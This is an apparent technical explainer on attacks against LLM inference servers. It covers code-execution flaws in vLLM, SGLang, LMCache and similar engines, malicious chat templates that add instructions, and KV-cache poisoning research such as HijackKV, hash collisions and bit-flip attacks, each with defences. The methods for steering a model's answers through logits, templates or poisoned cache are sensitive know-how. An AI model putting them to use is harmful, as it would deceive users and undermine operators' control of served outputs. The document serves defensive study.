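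The LMCache flaw became public on 7 October 2026, before a fix was available. The cache server listened only on its own machine by default, but LMCache's Kubernetes example opened it to every network, so anyone who copied the example would have exposed the server. LMCache released a fix within nine days. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), version 0.5.6 removes pickle, accepts only listed data types, restricts the example to the local machine and no longer runs the official container as root, the account with full control.

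| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2025-30165 | Old V0 engine, with one model split across machines | V0 off by default since 0.8.0 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | Image and video generation or separate encoder enabled, port reachable | 0.5.10 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-7301 | Image and video generation enabled, scheduler port reachable | None as of 18 May 2026 |
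| SGLang, CVE-2026-14890 | Expert-parallel backup enabled, port reachable | None as of 16 July 2026; operators can turn pickle off |
| LightLLM, CVE-2026-26220 and CVE-2026-90919 | Prefill and decode on separate machines for the first, Config Server port reachable for the second | No fixed release in either record |
| KTransformers, CVE-2026-63767 | Scheduler port reachable | Code change made after 0.6.3 |
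| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-76850 | Separate prefill and decode enabled, web interface reachable without an API key | 0.16.0 |
| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | Separate cache server, listening beyond its own machine | 0.5.6 |

Nearly all these flaws affect only systems that use features for spreading the work over several processes or machines. These features replace function calls inside one program with messages between programs, and pickle lets developers send those messages without defining a format. A large provider serving millions of users probably uses such features, while a company running one small model on one machine probably doesn't. The flaws therefore matter most where a changed output would reach the most people.

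This also explains some confusing severity scores. Meta gave the Llama Stack flaw 6.3 out of 10, while the security company Snyk gave it 9.3. JFrog, which found the LMCache flaw, scored it 9.8 and said the score applied to a server reachable from other machines. If the server accepts only local connections, a remote attacker can't use the flaw. Operators therefore have to compare each flaw's conditions with their own configuration, not just sort the flaws by score.

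### Model files that contain code

An attacker can also reach a server with no open ports if its operator downloads a model from a public site. A model file usually contains more than weights. A GGUF file, for example, can include its own chat template. The template can be written in Jinja, and the engine evaluates any expressions in it each time it builds a prompt.

SGLang evaluated some templates without restricting what their expressions could do. In CVE-2026-5760, an attacker publishes a model whose template contains hidden Python code, and a victim downloads and loads it. CERT/CC explains that the code runs when a request reaches the server's reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance to a query. The request can be harmless, and the attacker never has to connect to the server, so a firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't stop the attack.

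CERT/CC recommended using a restricted version of the template program that prevents templates from running arbitrary Python code. CERT/CC had received no patch from SGLang when it published its note in April. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which suggests that 0.5.11 contains the fix. The Hacker News notes that llama_cpp_python, a Python package for running models, had the same kind of flaw in 2024, and that vLLM addressed the same attack surface in late 2025.

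A restricted template can still do harm. Templates write part of the prompt, so a malicious one could add an instruction to every conversation, such as telling a shopping assistant to recommend one brand. The template would need no forbidden function to do this, and a restricted template program would process it correctly. The effect would resemble the February change to Grok's prompt, except that the instruction would come with the model.

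Crash records pose a similar but smaller risk. SGLang can save details of failed requests as pickle files, and CERT/CC warned in CVE-2026-3989 that a staff member who replays a malicious file would run the code in it. The attacker has to write to the crash record folder or persuade someone to open the file. Version 0.5.10 fixed this too.

### Requests that run code

An operator can keep internal sockets private and refuse unknown model files, but a public service has to accept requests. SGLang has an option that lets callers include a custom logit processor with a request. This is a small Python program that changes how the engine chooses the next token. SGLang unpacks the program with dill, so anyone who can send a request to a server with this option enabled can run code on it (CVE-2026-7304).

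The feature exists so that developers can set their own rules for choosing tokens, such as forbidding certain words, without restarting the server. It is off by default, but SecureLayer7 reports that SGLang's documentation recommends turning it on for the popular models DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4, and that the official deployment examples make the server reachable from every network.

CERT/CC writes that attackers can exploit this flaw only if the server's image and video mode is on. Antiproof, which found the flaw, lists only the option itself and a reachable server as requirements in *Three RCEs in SGLang*. Antiproof is probably right, because it traces this flaw back to version 0.4.1.post7 but the flaws in the image and video mode only to 0.5.5. Text-only servers may therefore be vulnerable too. As of June 2026, SecureLayer7 had found the vulnerable code in every release up to 0.5.12.post1.

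SecureLayer7 proposes that the operator install approved processors when the server starts and that callers select one by name. A caller could then ask for the rule that prevents repetition but could not send a new rule. This keeps most of the feature's usefulness, though a developer who wants a new rule would again have to ask the operator to install it.

Without pickle and dill, an engine could still run attackers' code, because it also has to decode pictures and videos. These formats contain only data, but an attacker can exploit a mistake in the program that reads them. For example, CVE-2026-22778 affected vLLM servers for models that accept video. An error message revealed an address in the server's memory, and a flaw in a video-decoding library then let a crafted file overwrite memory and run code. vLLM fixed the vulnerability in version 0.14.1.

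NVIDIA's Triton, a server for many kinds of model, had a comparable weakness. In August 2025, the cloud security company Wiz described how outsiders could combine three flaws to take over a Triton server. An error message revealed the private name of a memory area shared by Triton's processes, and an attacker could use that name to access the memory and eventually run code. Wiz said the attacker could then alter model responses or steal models and data. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07.

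### From running code to changing an answer

In the function y = S(W, c, r), an attacker who runs code in the serving process controls S. Suppose a shop's chatbot is about to tell a customer whether a refund is possible. The intruder could change its answer in several places:

- **The weights in memory.** The file on disk stays the same, so its fingerprint still matches. A small change to the weights may affect many unrelated answers, which makes precise control difficult.
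- **The template.** An added line, such as an instruction to refuse refunds, would shape every answer, but the model might not always obey it.
- **Token selection.** The intruder could raise or lower the score of particular words just before the engine chooses one.
- **The returned text.** The intruder could replace "no" with "yes" after the model has finished. This takes the least knowledge of the model.

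Token selection shows how small the change can be. The model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, called a logit, and the engine turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose only two tokens are plausible, "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 4. The probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e²), or 12%. If the intruder adds 5 to the score for "yes", its probability becomes 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or 95%. Custom logit processors adjust scores in the same way for legitimate purposes. The rest of the answer would then follow from "yes" and probably sound natural, because the model generates each token based on the earlier ones.

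In the published demonstrations, an outsider's code ran on an inference server but did not change a model's answer. Lumelsky recorded code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max. SecureLayer7's test created an empty file, owned by root, on an SGLang server. Oligo names control over hosted models as a possible result of the Llama Stack flaw, and Wiz says much the same about Triton.

An intruder who can run any program in a process that returns text to users can edit that text, and I see no reason to doubt that this would work. Changing the output is harder when the vulnerable process does something else. LMCache's server holds cached keys and values but not the weights, so an intruder would have to corrupt the cache or move to another machine. The Config Server in LightLLM helps LightLLM's other components connect, and an attacker might need a second flaw to change the answers from there.

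Most intruders may also prefer other uses of the server. Lumelsky mentions stealing secrets and mining cryptocurrency on the victim's GPUs, which bring in money regardless of the model's answers. Changing them would suit an attacker with a particular target, such as a fraudster who wants a model to approve one application.

Such an intruder would also be harder to notice. Orca advises operators to look for unexpected programs started by SGLang, new files in odd places and connections to unfamiliar addresses. Someone who edits answers inside the existing process needs none of these once the code is running. A change limited to one customer would barely affect averages, and the server's own logs might record the altered answer as if the model had written it. JFrog's advisory on LMCache doesn't give operators a way to check whether someone has already attacked their server. Orca knew of no attacks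 using the SGLang flaws it described when it published in March 2026, but, as with Feast, that is weak evidence that none happened.

### What each defence closes

No single measure covers every entrance:

| Defence | Internal socket | Model file | Code in a request | Crafted video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only messages | Stops code, but not false data | No effect | Stops code if callers choose processors by name | No effect |
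| Authenticated sockets | Stops outsiders, but not a compromised worker | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Private network for internal ports | Stops outsiders if every port obeys the setting | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Restricted templates | No effect | Stops code in templates, but not added instructions | No effect | No effect |
| Signatures and pinned hashes | No effect | Stop a replaced file, but not a malicious publisher | No effect | No effect |
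| Low-privilege container | Limits further damage | Limits further damage | Limits further damage | Limits further damage |

#### Data-only formats

Replacing pickle is the best of these repairs because it removes the cause of the socket flaws, but the replacement has to be complete. LMCache already used MessagePack (msgpack) before October 2026, yet an attacker could still exploit it because one type of field held pickled data.

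CERT/CC's proposed patch for SGLang had a similar gap. It tried msgpack first and fell back to pickle if that failed, to keep older parts of the program working. Orca pointed out that an attacker could trigger the fallback by sending data that msgpack rejects. The patch also restricted the socket to the local machine, which made the gap acceptable for a while, but the format change alone would not have stopped a remote attacker.

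A data-only format such as JSON prevents an outsider from using a message to make the receiver run Python code. But if the socket accepts messages from anyone, the outsider may still be able to forge a valid command, such as one to discard a cached block or load another adapter. The receiver must therefore also authenticate the sender.

#### Authentication and encryption

With an HMAC, the sender attaches a code computed from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the code and deserializes the message only if the two match. As with type checks, comparing the codes after unpickling is useless because an attacker's code may already have run.

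NVIDIA's fix for TensorRT-LLM requires messages to be signed with a key before pickle loads them, so an outsider without the key can't send a malicious pickle. But every worker process has the key, so an intruder who takes over one worker can sign malicious pickles for the others. A data-only format would stop the intruder from spreading this way, and I would use it together with signing.

Lumelsky recommends HMAC or TLS, the encryption that protects web pages. Messages between engine processes can contain customers' questions, and of the two, only TLS keeps eavesdroppers from reading them. If the operator gives each process its own TLS certificate, the receiver can tell a scheduler from a cache server and refuse commands that the sender has no reason to give.

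#### Private networks

Operators can apply network rules without waiting for a patch, and every advisory on the socket flaws that offers a workaround recommends them. An internal port should listen only on the local machine or on a network reserved for the engine's own machines. But The Hacker News notes that with LMCache, any machine that can still connect can run code. In a Kubernetes cluster shared by several teams, that may include an unrelated web application with its own flaw.

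The address setting may also not work as it appears to. vLLM set a private address for its service that passes cached data between machines, but PyTorch listened on every address and used the private one only for outgoing connections. According to OSV, PyTorch's developers considered this intentional, so vLLM added a workaround. Stepansky found that SGLang ignored its own address setting. A company should therefore test from another machine which ports are open instead of relying on the configuration file.

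LMDeploy shows why outgoing connections need rules too. Its engine fetched messages from an address that the caller supplied through the web interface, and NVD's *CVE-2026-76850 Detail* calls the sender of those messages "caller-controlled". A firewall that blocks strangers from connecting to the internal port would not have stopped the attack, because the engine itself opened the connection. A rule that lets the engine contact only its known partners would have stopped it, as would an API key on the web interface, which LMDeploy doesn't require by default.

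Network rules can't protect a public service from its own callers. For CVE-2026-7304, SecureLayer7 suggests turning off the option or putting the server behind a proxy that requires a login. A login limits access to the company's customers, but any of them could still send code. The proxy can also reject requests that contain a custom processor.

#### Low-privilege containers

A container runs a program with its own files and limited access to the rest of the machine. If LMCache runs as an ordinary user instead of root, an intruder has less power to change system files or break out of the container. A read-only file system can prevent permanent changes, so restarting from a clean image removes the intruder's code.

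None of this protects the current answers. The inference engine needs access to the weights, the prompts and the outgoing text, and any code an attacker runs inside it has the same access. Containers work better when the operator separates tasks. For example, the operator can decode videos in a separate process that has no access to the weights or the outgoing text. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the decoder then controls only the decoded pictures. They could still feed the model a false image, but would need another flaw to rewrite its replies.

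#### Signed model files

To sign a model, the publisher hashes every file in its folder, lists the names and hashes, and signs the list. The operator verifies the signature and recomputes each hash before loading anything. The list has to include the template and configuration files as well as the weights, or an attacker could change any file left out.

A valid signature proves that whoever held the key approved the files and that nobody has altered them since. The check fails if an attacker breaks into a download site and replaces a well-known laboratory's model, but it passes if the attacker opens an account under a new name and signs a useful reranking model that contains a malicious template. It also passes if the attacker signs with a key stolen from an honest publisher.

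An operator can pin a model by recording the exact hash of a version that staff have examined, so that the server refuses any other version. This protects against a publisher who releases a harmless model and later adds malicious code under the same name, even if the new version has a valid signature. But if the pinned version was already malicious, every server will still load it.

Staff therefore have to examine the file before pinning it. They can read a template, which is usually short, or replace it with their own. They can reject pickled weights and accept only a format such as safetensors, which holds arrays of numbers and a description of their sizes. The weights are much harder to examine. A publisher could train a model to favour one company's products, and a reviewer would see no obvious sign of it in billions of numbers. Loading such a file runs no hidden code, and its signature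 and hash would both be correct.

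## Changing a model's answers through its cached state

An attacker who can't run code on an inference server may still be able to change its answers through the KV cache, the keys and values that the engine has stored for reuse. Some of these attacks need only an ordinary account, while others need write access to the cache or a program running on the same GPU. Researchers have demonstrated them on their own machines, and none of their papers reports an attack on a live service.

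### Why the preceding text matters

Suppose a shop's chatbot runs on an engine that all its customers share, and consider three passages:

- **Passage A** is the operator's standing instructions.
- **Passage B** is something an attacker typed.
- **Passage C** is the shop's refund policy, which many customers' requests include.

The attacker sends A, B and C in that order. The engine processes C after B, so the keys and values it stores for C also reflect B. Later, a customer asks about a refund, and the chatbot's software sends the engine A, C and the question, but not B.

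If the engine reuses only identical beginnings (prefixes), it compares each new request with the stored text from the first token. Suppose the attacker's stored text is A followed by B, and the customer's request is A followed by C. The match ends after A, so the engine computes C afresh and the attacker's text has no effect on the customer's answer.

An engine that reuses a passage wherever it appears checks only whether the text of C matches, then loads the numbers it computed when C came after B. The attacker's text can therefore influence the customer's answer, and inspecting the customer's request won't reveal this because the request contains only the shop's own words.

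Zhang and colleagues explain why prefix-only reuse avoids this problem. The key and value at position t depend on every token up to that point:

(kₜ, vₜ) = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

If two requests have the same first S tokens, f receives the same inputs at each of those positions and returns the same keys and values. An attacker whose request begins with the same tokens as a customer's therefore stores only what the engine would have computed for the customer. The inputs for passage C differ because the attacker's request included B and the customer's did not.

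Developers accept this mismatch because prefix matching misses many chances to reuse cached text. A service that looks up documents may place the same document second in one request and fifth in the next. Matching text regardless of its position can find up to 60% of a request's text in the cache, according to earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite. LMCache supports this kind of reuse, whereas vLLM's own cache matches only prefixes.

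The mismatch harms answers even without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that putting other text before a passage changed its keys by about 50% and its values by about 25%, while random noise of 20% was enough to alter a model's output. Llama-3.1-8B answered 73% of one set of questions correctly without reuse and 58% with it. Developers had treated this as a quality problem and made their systems recompute 10% to 20% of the reused tokens in the new context. One such method, CacheBlend, raised accuracy to 68%.

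### The HijackKV experiments

HijackKV, which Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, is an attack that exploits this error. The attacker picks a common passage, a likely question and a wrong answer. A program then searches on a private copy of the model for a short string of tokens to place before the passage. It repeatedly changes tokens and keeps the changes that make the wrong answer more likely when the model later uses the passage's stored keys and values. The attacker sends the finished string and the passage to the real service as an ordinary request.

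The tests used four question-answering datasets, two on general knowledge (HotpotQA and SQuAD) and two on medicine (MedQA and PubMedQA). Zhang and colleagues drew 200 questions from each, all paired with a text containing the answer, and had a language model write a wrong answer to each question as the attacker's target. They mainly attacked three open models with about 8 billion parameters each, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and they simulated the cache systems. By default, 30% of the customer's context came from the attacker's stored entries, and the system recomputed 10% of the reused tokens.

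Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 94% in a single attempt, but averaging their main results shows that this figure counts any changed answer. The models gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time, which is still very high and is a better measure of the attacker's control.

They then made the attack harder, using Llama-3.1-8B and HotpotQA. The ranges below cover three methods of choosing which tokens to recompute:

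| Condition | Attacker's chosen answer |
|---|---|
| Default settings | 85% to 94% |
| Attacker's entries supply only 10% of the context | 53% to 71% |
| System recomputes 50% of reused tokens | 31% to 49% |
| 1,024 tokens of unrelated text come before the question | 48% to 58% |
| 2,048 tokens of unrelated text come before the question | 46% to 48% |

According to the paper's abstract, the attack is still effective at 50% recomputation. At that level, the defence cut the average success rate by more than half, to 39%, but a chatbot that gave about four in ten customers a planted answer would still be a serious failure.

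The attacker doesn't need to guess the customer's exact words. When Zhang and colleagues rephrased each question in five ways, the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. But the attack works much less often without a search for the right string. A random string never worked, a plain instruction to give the wrong answer worked 17.5% of the time, and a longer passage of false information worked 23.5% of the time. An ordinary customer is therefore unlikely to plant a particular wrong answer by accident.

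#### What limits the attack

Most of these tests were white-box, meaning the attacker had an exact copy of the target model. This is realistic when a company runs a well-known open model unchanged, because anyone can download it. An attacker facing a private or modified model has to prepare the string on a different model.

Zhang and colleagues prepared strings on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on other models. On the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, 75% of answers changed, but only 37% became the attacker's chosen answer. Qwen3-8B gave similar results, with 86% and 35%. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, 88% changed and 11% became the chosen answer. Llama-3.2-3B was the easiest to steer, giving the chosen answer 42% to 46% of the time. An attacker who prepares strings on a different model from the target can still change most answers, but in these tests could dictate fewer than half of them.

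The attacker's version of the passage also has to enter the cache first. If a legitimate request has already stored the refund policy, the engine will probably keep using that copy. This makes popular passages hard to poison, but a poisoned copy of a rarely used passage seldom reaches a victim. Zhang and colleagues consider the best targets to be moderately popular material such as shared documents, code files or instructions for AI agents. An attacker can test whether a passage is already stored by timing the response. This test was right 81% of the time after one query, but the query may itself store a clean copy.

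The main experiments assume that the attacker has already won this race, so their success rates don't predict how often an attack on a live service would work. If the attacker won it for only one passage in ten, a 90% success rate would fall to 9%. Replaying real customer traffic would be the obvious way to measure how often the attacker wins, but Zhang and colleagues did not do this.

### Poisoning through stored reasoning

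Some newer systems store a model's reasoning as well as documents. They save the keys and values from earlier answers and reuse them when someone asks a similar question, because good reasoning about one problem can help with a similar one. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, October 2026) describes an attack on such a system using only its chat interface.

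The system discards the model's preliminary reasoning and keeps only the response. However, it computed the response's keys and values while the reasoning was still in context, so they carry some of the reasoning's influence, just as passage C carried some of B's. The attacker uses ordinary conversation to lead the model through misleading reasoning to a wrong answer, then has the system save that response.

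Zhu and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on difficult science questions and two sets of programming problems. When the victim asked the exact question the attacker had prepared for, the attack succeeded 40% to 79% of the time, depending on the model and task. When the system had to pick stored responses for a different but related question, the rate fell to between 16% and 46%. The store in that test appears to have held only poisoned entries, so the rate should be lower still in a real store, which would also hold unpoisoned ones.

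The attack did better than HijackKV in eight of nine comparisons, but Zhu and colleagues gave HijackKV a limited search budget, so the results are better evidence of how easy the newer attack is to prepare than of how well it works. It took about 10 seconds to prepare each example, compared with about 800 for HijackKV, and didn't need access to the model's internals.

This attack is also easier to see because the saved response contains the attacker's answer in plain text. Some of the attack's effect therefore comes from words that a reviewer could read. To separate this effect from the hidden influence, Zhu and colleagues recomputed the same responses without the misleading reasoning. The attack became less successful for every model and task, which shows that the hidden influence also contributes.

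A program that looks for malicious instructions flagged only 1% of the saved responses. The low rate is unsurprising, because a confidently wrong answer to a science question contains no malicious instruction. A second model that tried to solve the problem might catch many more. With HijackKV, this check would find nothing wrong, because the stored passage is the shop's genuine refund policy.

### When two inputs share one entry

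Prefix-only reuse relies on the engine recognising identical text. Engines compare hashes to save time, and if two different texts have the same hash, the engine loads the keys and values for the wrong one.

In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) used such a collision to attack vLLM 0.6.4. That version relied on Python's built-in hash function, which is fast but doesn't stop an attacker from finding collisions. In about 30 minutes on two processor cores, for roughly five cents, they found malicious text with the same hash as part of a system prompt. Later requests with the genuine prompt loaded the malicious text's cached state.

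The test prompt had the same structure as the one xAI publishes for Grok. The attacker has to know the prompt's exact text, so publishing it makes this attack easier, although it also helps outsiders notice unauthorised edits. The attacker also has to store the malicious entry before an honest request stores the real one. Several chat services put the date in their system prompts, so the prompt changes and gives an attacker a new opportunity each day. Comparing the prompt file with its approved hash would not reveal the attack because the attack doesn't change the file.

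Images caused a similar problem because vLLM's hash covered an image's pixel data but not its width and height. Wu and colleagues built a moderation bot for a cat lovers' club that was supposed to reject photos of dogs. They changed a dog photo's width and height while keeping the same pixel data, which made the image unrecognisable, and the bot found no dog in it. When they submitted the original photo, vLLM reused the state stored for the altered version and the bot accepted the photo. vLLM's developers have since added image dimensions to the hash and introduced stronger hashing for text.

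#### LMCache's 16-bit identifiers

LMCache introduced a weaker version of image matching in 2025. The feature saves a lot of time: in an example from LMCache (2025), a repeated image took about 1 second instead of 18. But the code shortened each image's identifier to 16 bits, which allows only N = 65,536 different values. The average number of images before two share a value is about

√(πN / 2) ≈ 321

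In tests of the function described in VulDB's *LMCache 729ff73 Cache poisoning*, the first collision came after about 260 images on average. Among 1,000 images, we would expect seven or eight colliding pairs even if nobody tried to cause them. Collisions appear this soon because of the birthday problem, which also explains why two people in a small group often share a birthday.

A collision changes an answer only if the rest of the request also matches. Suppose two employees upload different receipts to an expenses chatbot that always uses the same instructions. If the receipts' identifiers collide, the second employee may get an answer about the first employee's receipt. This is an integrity failure, and also a confidentiality failure if the receipt is private.

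OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) lists LMCache versions 0.3.1 to 0.5.4 as affected and 0.5.5 as fixed. Operators need at least 0.5.6, because that release also fixes a code-execution flaw.

The published severity scores differ widely. OSV lists 1.1 out of 10, GitLab's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) lists 3.6, and the person who reported the flaw proposed 7.4. The low scores are based on the assumptions that the attacker already has access to the machine and that the attack is difficult. The reporter assumed that anyone could send images over the network, which better fits a public service that accepts uploads. But the reporter tested only the function that shortens the identifiers and did not demonstrate a changed answer on a running server, so 7.4 may be too high.

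#### Caches of complete answers

Some services store complete answers in a semantic cache. When a new question is similar enough to an old one, they return the stored answer without running the model. An attacker doesn't need a hash collision, because the cache accepts approximate matches by design.

Wu and colleagues attacked GPTCache, a popular program of this type, in a simulated customer service system. They planted answers that steered people who wanted to cancel a subscription towards a competitor. On average, 66% of the test questions retrieved a planted answer. Having a small language model check each match reduced this to 27%, but such a check typically delays the start of the answer by 0.2 to 3 seconds. A stricter similarity threshold also helped, but it reduced legitimate matches too.

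### Attackers who can write to memory

The prefix argument also depends on nobody changing the numbers after the engine stores them. Three groups of researchers tested what happens when someone does, assuming access that ranged from full control of the cache to the ability to flip a single bit.

#### History Swapping

In History Swapping, the attacker can read and write the cached keys and values, either in storage or while the system moves them between machines. An intruder who exploited LMCache's code-execution flaw would have roughly this access. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) asked four Qwen 3 models to explain how to extract espresso. Partway through each answer, they overwrote part of the cache with keys and values from an explanation of the life cycle of stars.

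The topic changed in 64 of 324 runs, or about 20%. All 64 were runs that overwrote the cache in every layer of the model. A third of the runs appear to have used that setting, so an attacker who knew to use it would have succeeded about 59% of the time. Changing only a quarter of the layers never shifted the topic.

Even with full access, the results were hard to predict. In one set of runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, when a quarter of the stored tokens were replaced, the model kept writing about coffee for about 800 tokens before switching to stars. Replacing half made it repeat itself until it ran out of space. Replacing three quarters switched the topic at once, but the model still ended with a table of coffee variables. Ganesh and colleagues tried only this pair of topics. An intruder who controls the process that returns the text could edit it directly, so History Swapping matters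 mainly when an intruder can reach the cache but not the text.

#### One flipped bit in one request

CacheTrap needs much less access. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same GPU and flips one bit of the cache with Rowhammer. In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) assume the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its weights or training data. They searched for sensitive positions in public models, then attacked versions they had fine-tuned for particular tasks.

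Flipping one bit can greatly change a number because of how computers store fractions. A 16-bit floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a mantissa that holds its digits. In the FP16 format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. If this happens to an influential number in the cache, the result can overwhelm everything else the model has taken from the text.

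Across five models and four classification tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, a flip at the right position made the model give the attacker's chosen category whatever the question was, at least 97% of the time and usually 100%. Yamamoto and Matsuura point out that every answer came from a short fixed list, so the results don't show that one flip can make a chatbot write a particular sentence.

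The flip affects only one request, so timing matters. On an NVIDIA A6000 card, the engine took about 226 milliseconds to process a 512-token prompt, and causing a flip took 23 to 32 milliseconds. Al Nahian and colleagues report that they completed the attack physically on this card. Their description is unclear about which bit they flipped. It identifies the bit as both bit 15 and the highest exponent bit, but bit 15 of an FP16 number is its sign bit when numbering starts from zero. The software results do not depend on this detail.

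#### One flipped bit in a shared prompt

A flip in a shared system prompt lasts longer and reaches every request that uses the damaged block. Yamamoto and Matsuura measured how much harm this would do. They simulated flips at 30 random positions in a cached prompt for Qwen3-8B, choosing bits that leave the model's answers fluent, and scored the answers on several tasks. For one of those bits, the results were:

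| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 13% | 0.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% |
| Trivia questions | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Most changes were harmless rewordings or different ways of reaching the right answer. Some would have happened without the flip, because processing a request alongside different requests causes small rounding differences. On the reasoning task, those differences alone made 1.5% of answers wrong, so the flip itself added perhaps two or three percentage points to the error rate.

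The damage grows as more requests read the damaged block. If a million requests read it and 0.3% of answers become wrong, about 3,000 answers will be wrong. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite traffic from one large provider in which blocks of system prompts stayed in use for up to 20 hours. However, the attacker can't choose which answers go wrong or what they say, so the attack is poorly suited to fraud. Almost all the wrong answers were to questions the model sometimes gets wrong anyway, so the operator would have trouble distinguishing them from ordinary mistakes.

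They also told the model not to give medical advice. In 11 of the 30 cases, a flip led it to refuse as instructed but then make a medical claim, for example that a stiff neck might come from a pillow. All of these claims came in response to just two of the 100 test requests.

#### Flips in the weights

GPUHammer, the 2025 attack that reduced models' accuracy by up to 80%, altered the weights instead of the cache. It requires the same access as CacheTrap. A damaged weight affects every request until the engine reloads the model, whereas a damaged cache block affects only the requests that use it before the engine discards it.

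Making a model suddenly lose most of its accuracy is useful for sabotage but easy to notice. Attackers can also damage weights more selectively. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite PrisonBreak, in which at most 25 bit flips make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. An operator can detect changed weights by periodically hashing them in GPU memory and comparing the result with the original hash, because the weights should not change while the model is serving customers.

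### What the defences cost in speed

Strong hashes and checksums add so little delay that speed is no reason to leave them out. But neither stops HijackKV, because in that attack the engine matches the text correctly and stores exactly the numbers it computed. Stopping the attack requires reusing less cached state.

| Defence | Cost in speed | HijackKV | Hash collisions | Flips in cached blocks |
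|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cache or salt for each customer | Each customer's first request recomputes shared text | Protects other customers | Protects other customers | Limits a flip to one customer |
| Prefix-only reuse | No reuse when the preceding text differs | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| SHA-256 for cache labels | 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds per token | No effect | Stops them if the engine keeps enough of the hash | No effect |
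| Recomputing 80% of reused tokens | About 3.5 times the cost of recomputing 20% | Cuts success to about 12% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Checksum on each block | Negligible | No effect | No effect | Detected all 120 test flips |
| Error-correcting memory | 3% to 10% slower on machine learning tasks | No effect | No effect | Corrects single flips and detects most others |

#### Separating customers

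A cache salt is a value that the engine includes when it computes a block's hash. If each customer has a different secret salt, identical texts from two customers get different hashes, and the engine never shares their entries. vLLM offers this as an option. Separate salts stop a stranger from using HijackKV on a shop's customers, as long as every cache in the system applies them, including add-ons such as LMCache.

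How much computation the cache saves depends on how often customers return. If a customer sends m requests while the entry remains in memory, the engine has to compute the shared text for only 1/m of them. The cache therefore avoids 95% of the work on that text for a customer who sends 20 requests, but none for a customer who sends one. Separate copies also take up more memory, so the engine may have to discard entries sooner.

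A provider that serves many companies can lose far fewer cache hits by giving each company one salt. In the traffic that Yamamoto and Matsuura cite, most hits came from fixed system prompts, which a company's users could still share. But an employee could then poison a document that colleagues use. Companies that worry about this can give departments their own salts, or at least separate public users from staff.

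#### Giving up reuse in new positions

Prefix-only reuse is the most dependable remedy for HijackKV. A chatbot with a long system prompt and short questions would lose little speed, because the prompt always comes first. A service that combines several retrieved documents in varying orders would lose much more speed, but its answers would improve. In the HijackKV tests, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 73% without the mismatched state and 58% to 68% with it.

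If this isn't practical for a service, it can compute each approved document's keys and values separately in advance, and never store documents from customers' requests. An attacker then can't put text before the document. Zhang and colleagues say their attack is less applicable to such systems. The stored keys and values would still lack the context of the customer's request, so some accuracy would still be lost.

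#### Better hashes

In a vLLM forum discussion, *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a developer found that hashing 50,000 tokens took 0.83 milliseconds with Python's built-in function and 3.64 milliseconds with SHA-256. Wu and colleagues give a higher figure of 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token. Even at 200 nanoseconds, a 512-token prompt would take only 0.1 milliseconds longer, and the A6000 took 226 milliseconds to process a prompt of that length.

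Starting the hash from a secret random number adds no computing time. Wu and colleagues estimate that it would raise the cost of an attack on vLLM's old hash from five cents to about $88 million, because the attacker could no longer search for collisions offline. Machines that share a cache must use the same secret.

The software also has to keep enough of the hash. For some image identifiers, LMCache computed a full SHA-256 hash and then used only its first two bytes. The reporter suggested keeping eight bytes, which would make accidental collisions very rare. An attacker who can choose both images could still find a colliding pair after about five billion attempts, which is feasible on ordinary computers, so a longer hash would be safer.

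#### Recomputing more of the text

Recomputing enough tokens to stop HijackKV takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues combined two existing methods of choosing which tokens to recompute, and found that the attack still succeeded 73% of the time after they recomputed 20% of the tokens. Recomputing 80% reduced this to 11.5% but took about 3.5 times as much computation. Choosing the tokens that the question draws on most reduced the attack's success rate to 49.5% at 20% recomputation, but had no advantage over the combined method at 80%.

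An attacker can also prepare for this defence by including recomputation in the search for the string, which raised the attack's success by up to 19%. Full recomputation stops the attack but removes the benefit of the cache. LMCache's example image would then take about 18 seconds instead of 1.

Discarding part of the cache was less effective. Two methods designed to block other attacks removed half of the stored entries, and HijackKV still succeeded 79% of the time. These methods tend to keep the entries that influence the answer most, which include the attacker's.

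Zhang and colleagues also propose, but did not test, recomputing a sample of each cache entry and rejecting the entry if the recomputed values differ too much from the cached ones. Choosing a threshold may be difficult because legitimate reuse already changes the keys by about half.

#### Checksums and memory protection

Yamamoto and Matsuura's checksum detected all 120 flips they injected and raised no false alarms. The engine checks each block before using it, so a flip can affect at most one batch of requests instead of every request for the next 20 hours, unless it occurs between a check and the use that follows. CacheTrap would probably escape detection because it flips a bit while the engine is still processing the request.

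A plain checksum doesn't stop History Swapping if the attacker can replace the checksum along with the block. A message authentication code would stop it if the attacker can't reach the key, but computing a code for every block would take longer than computing a checksum. Ganesh and colleagues did not test any defence.

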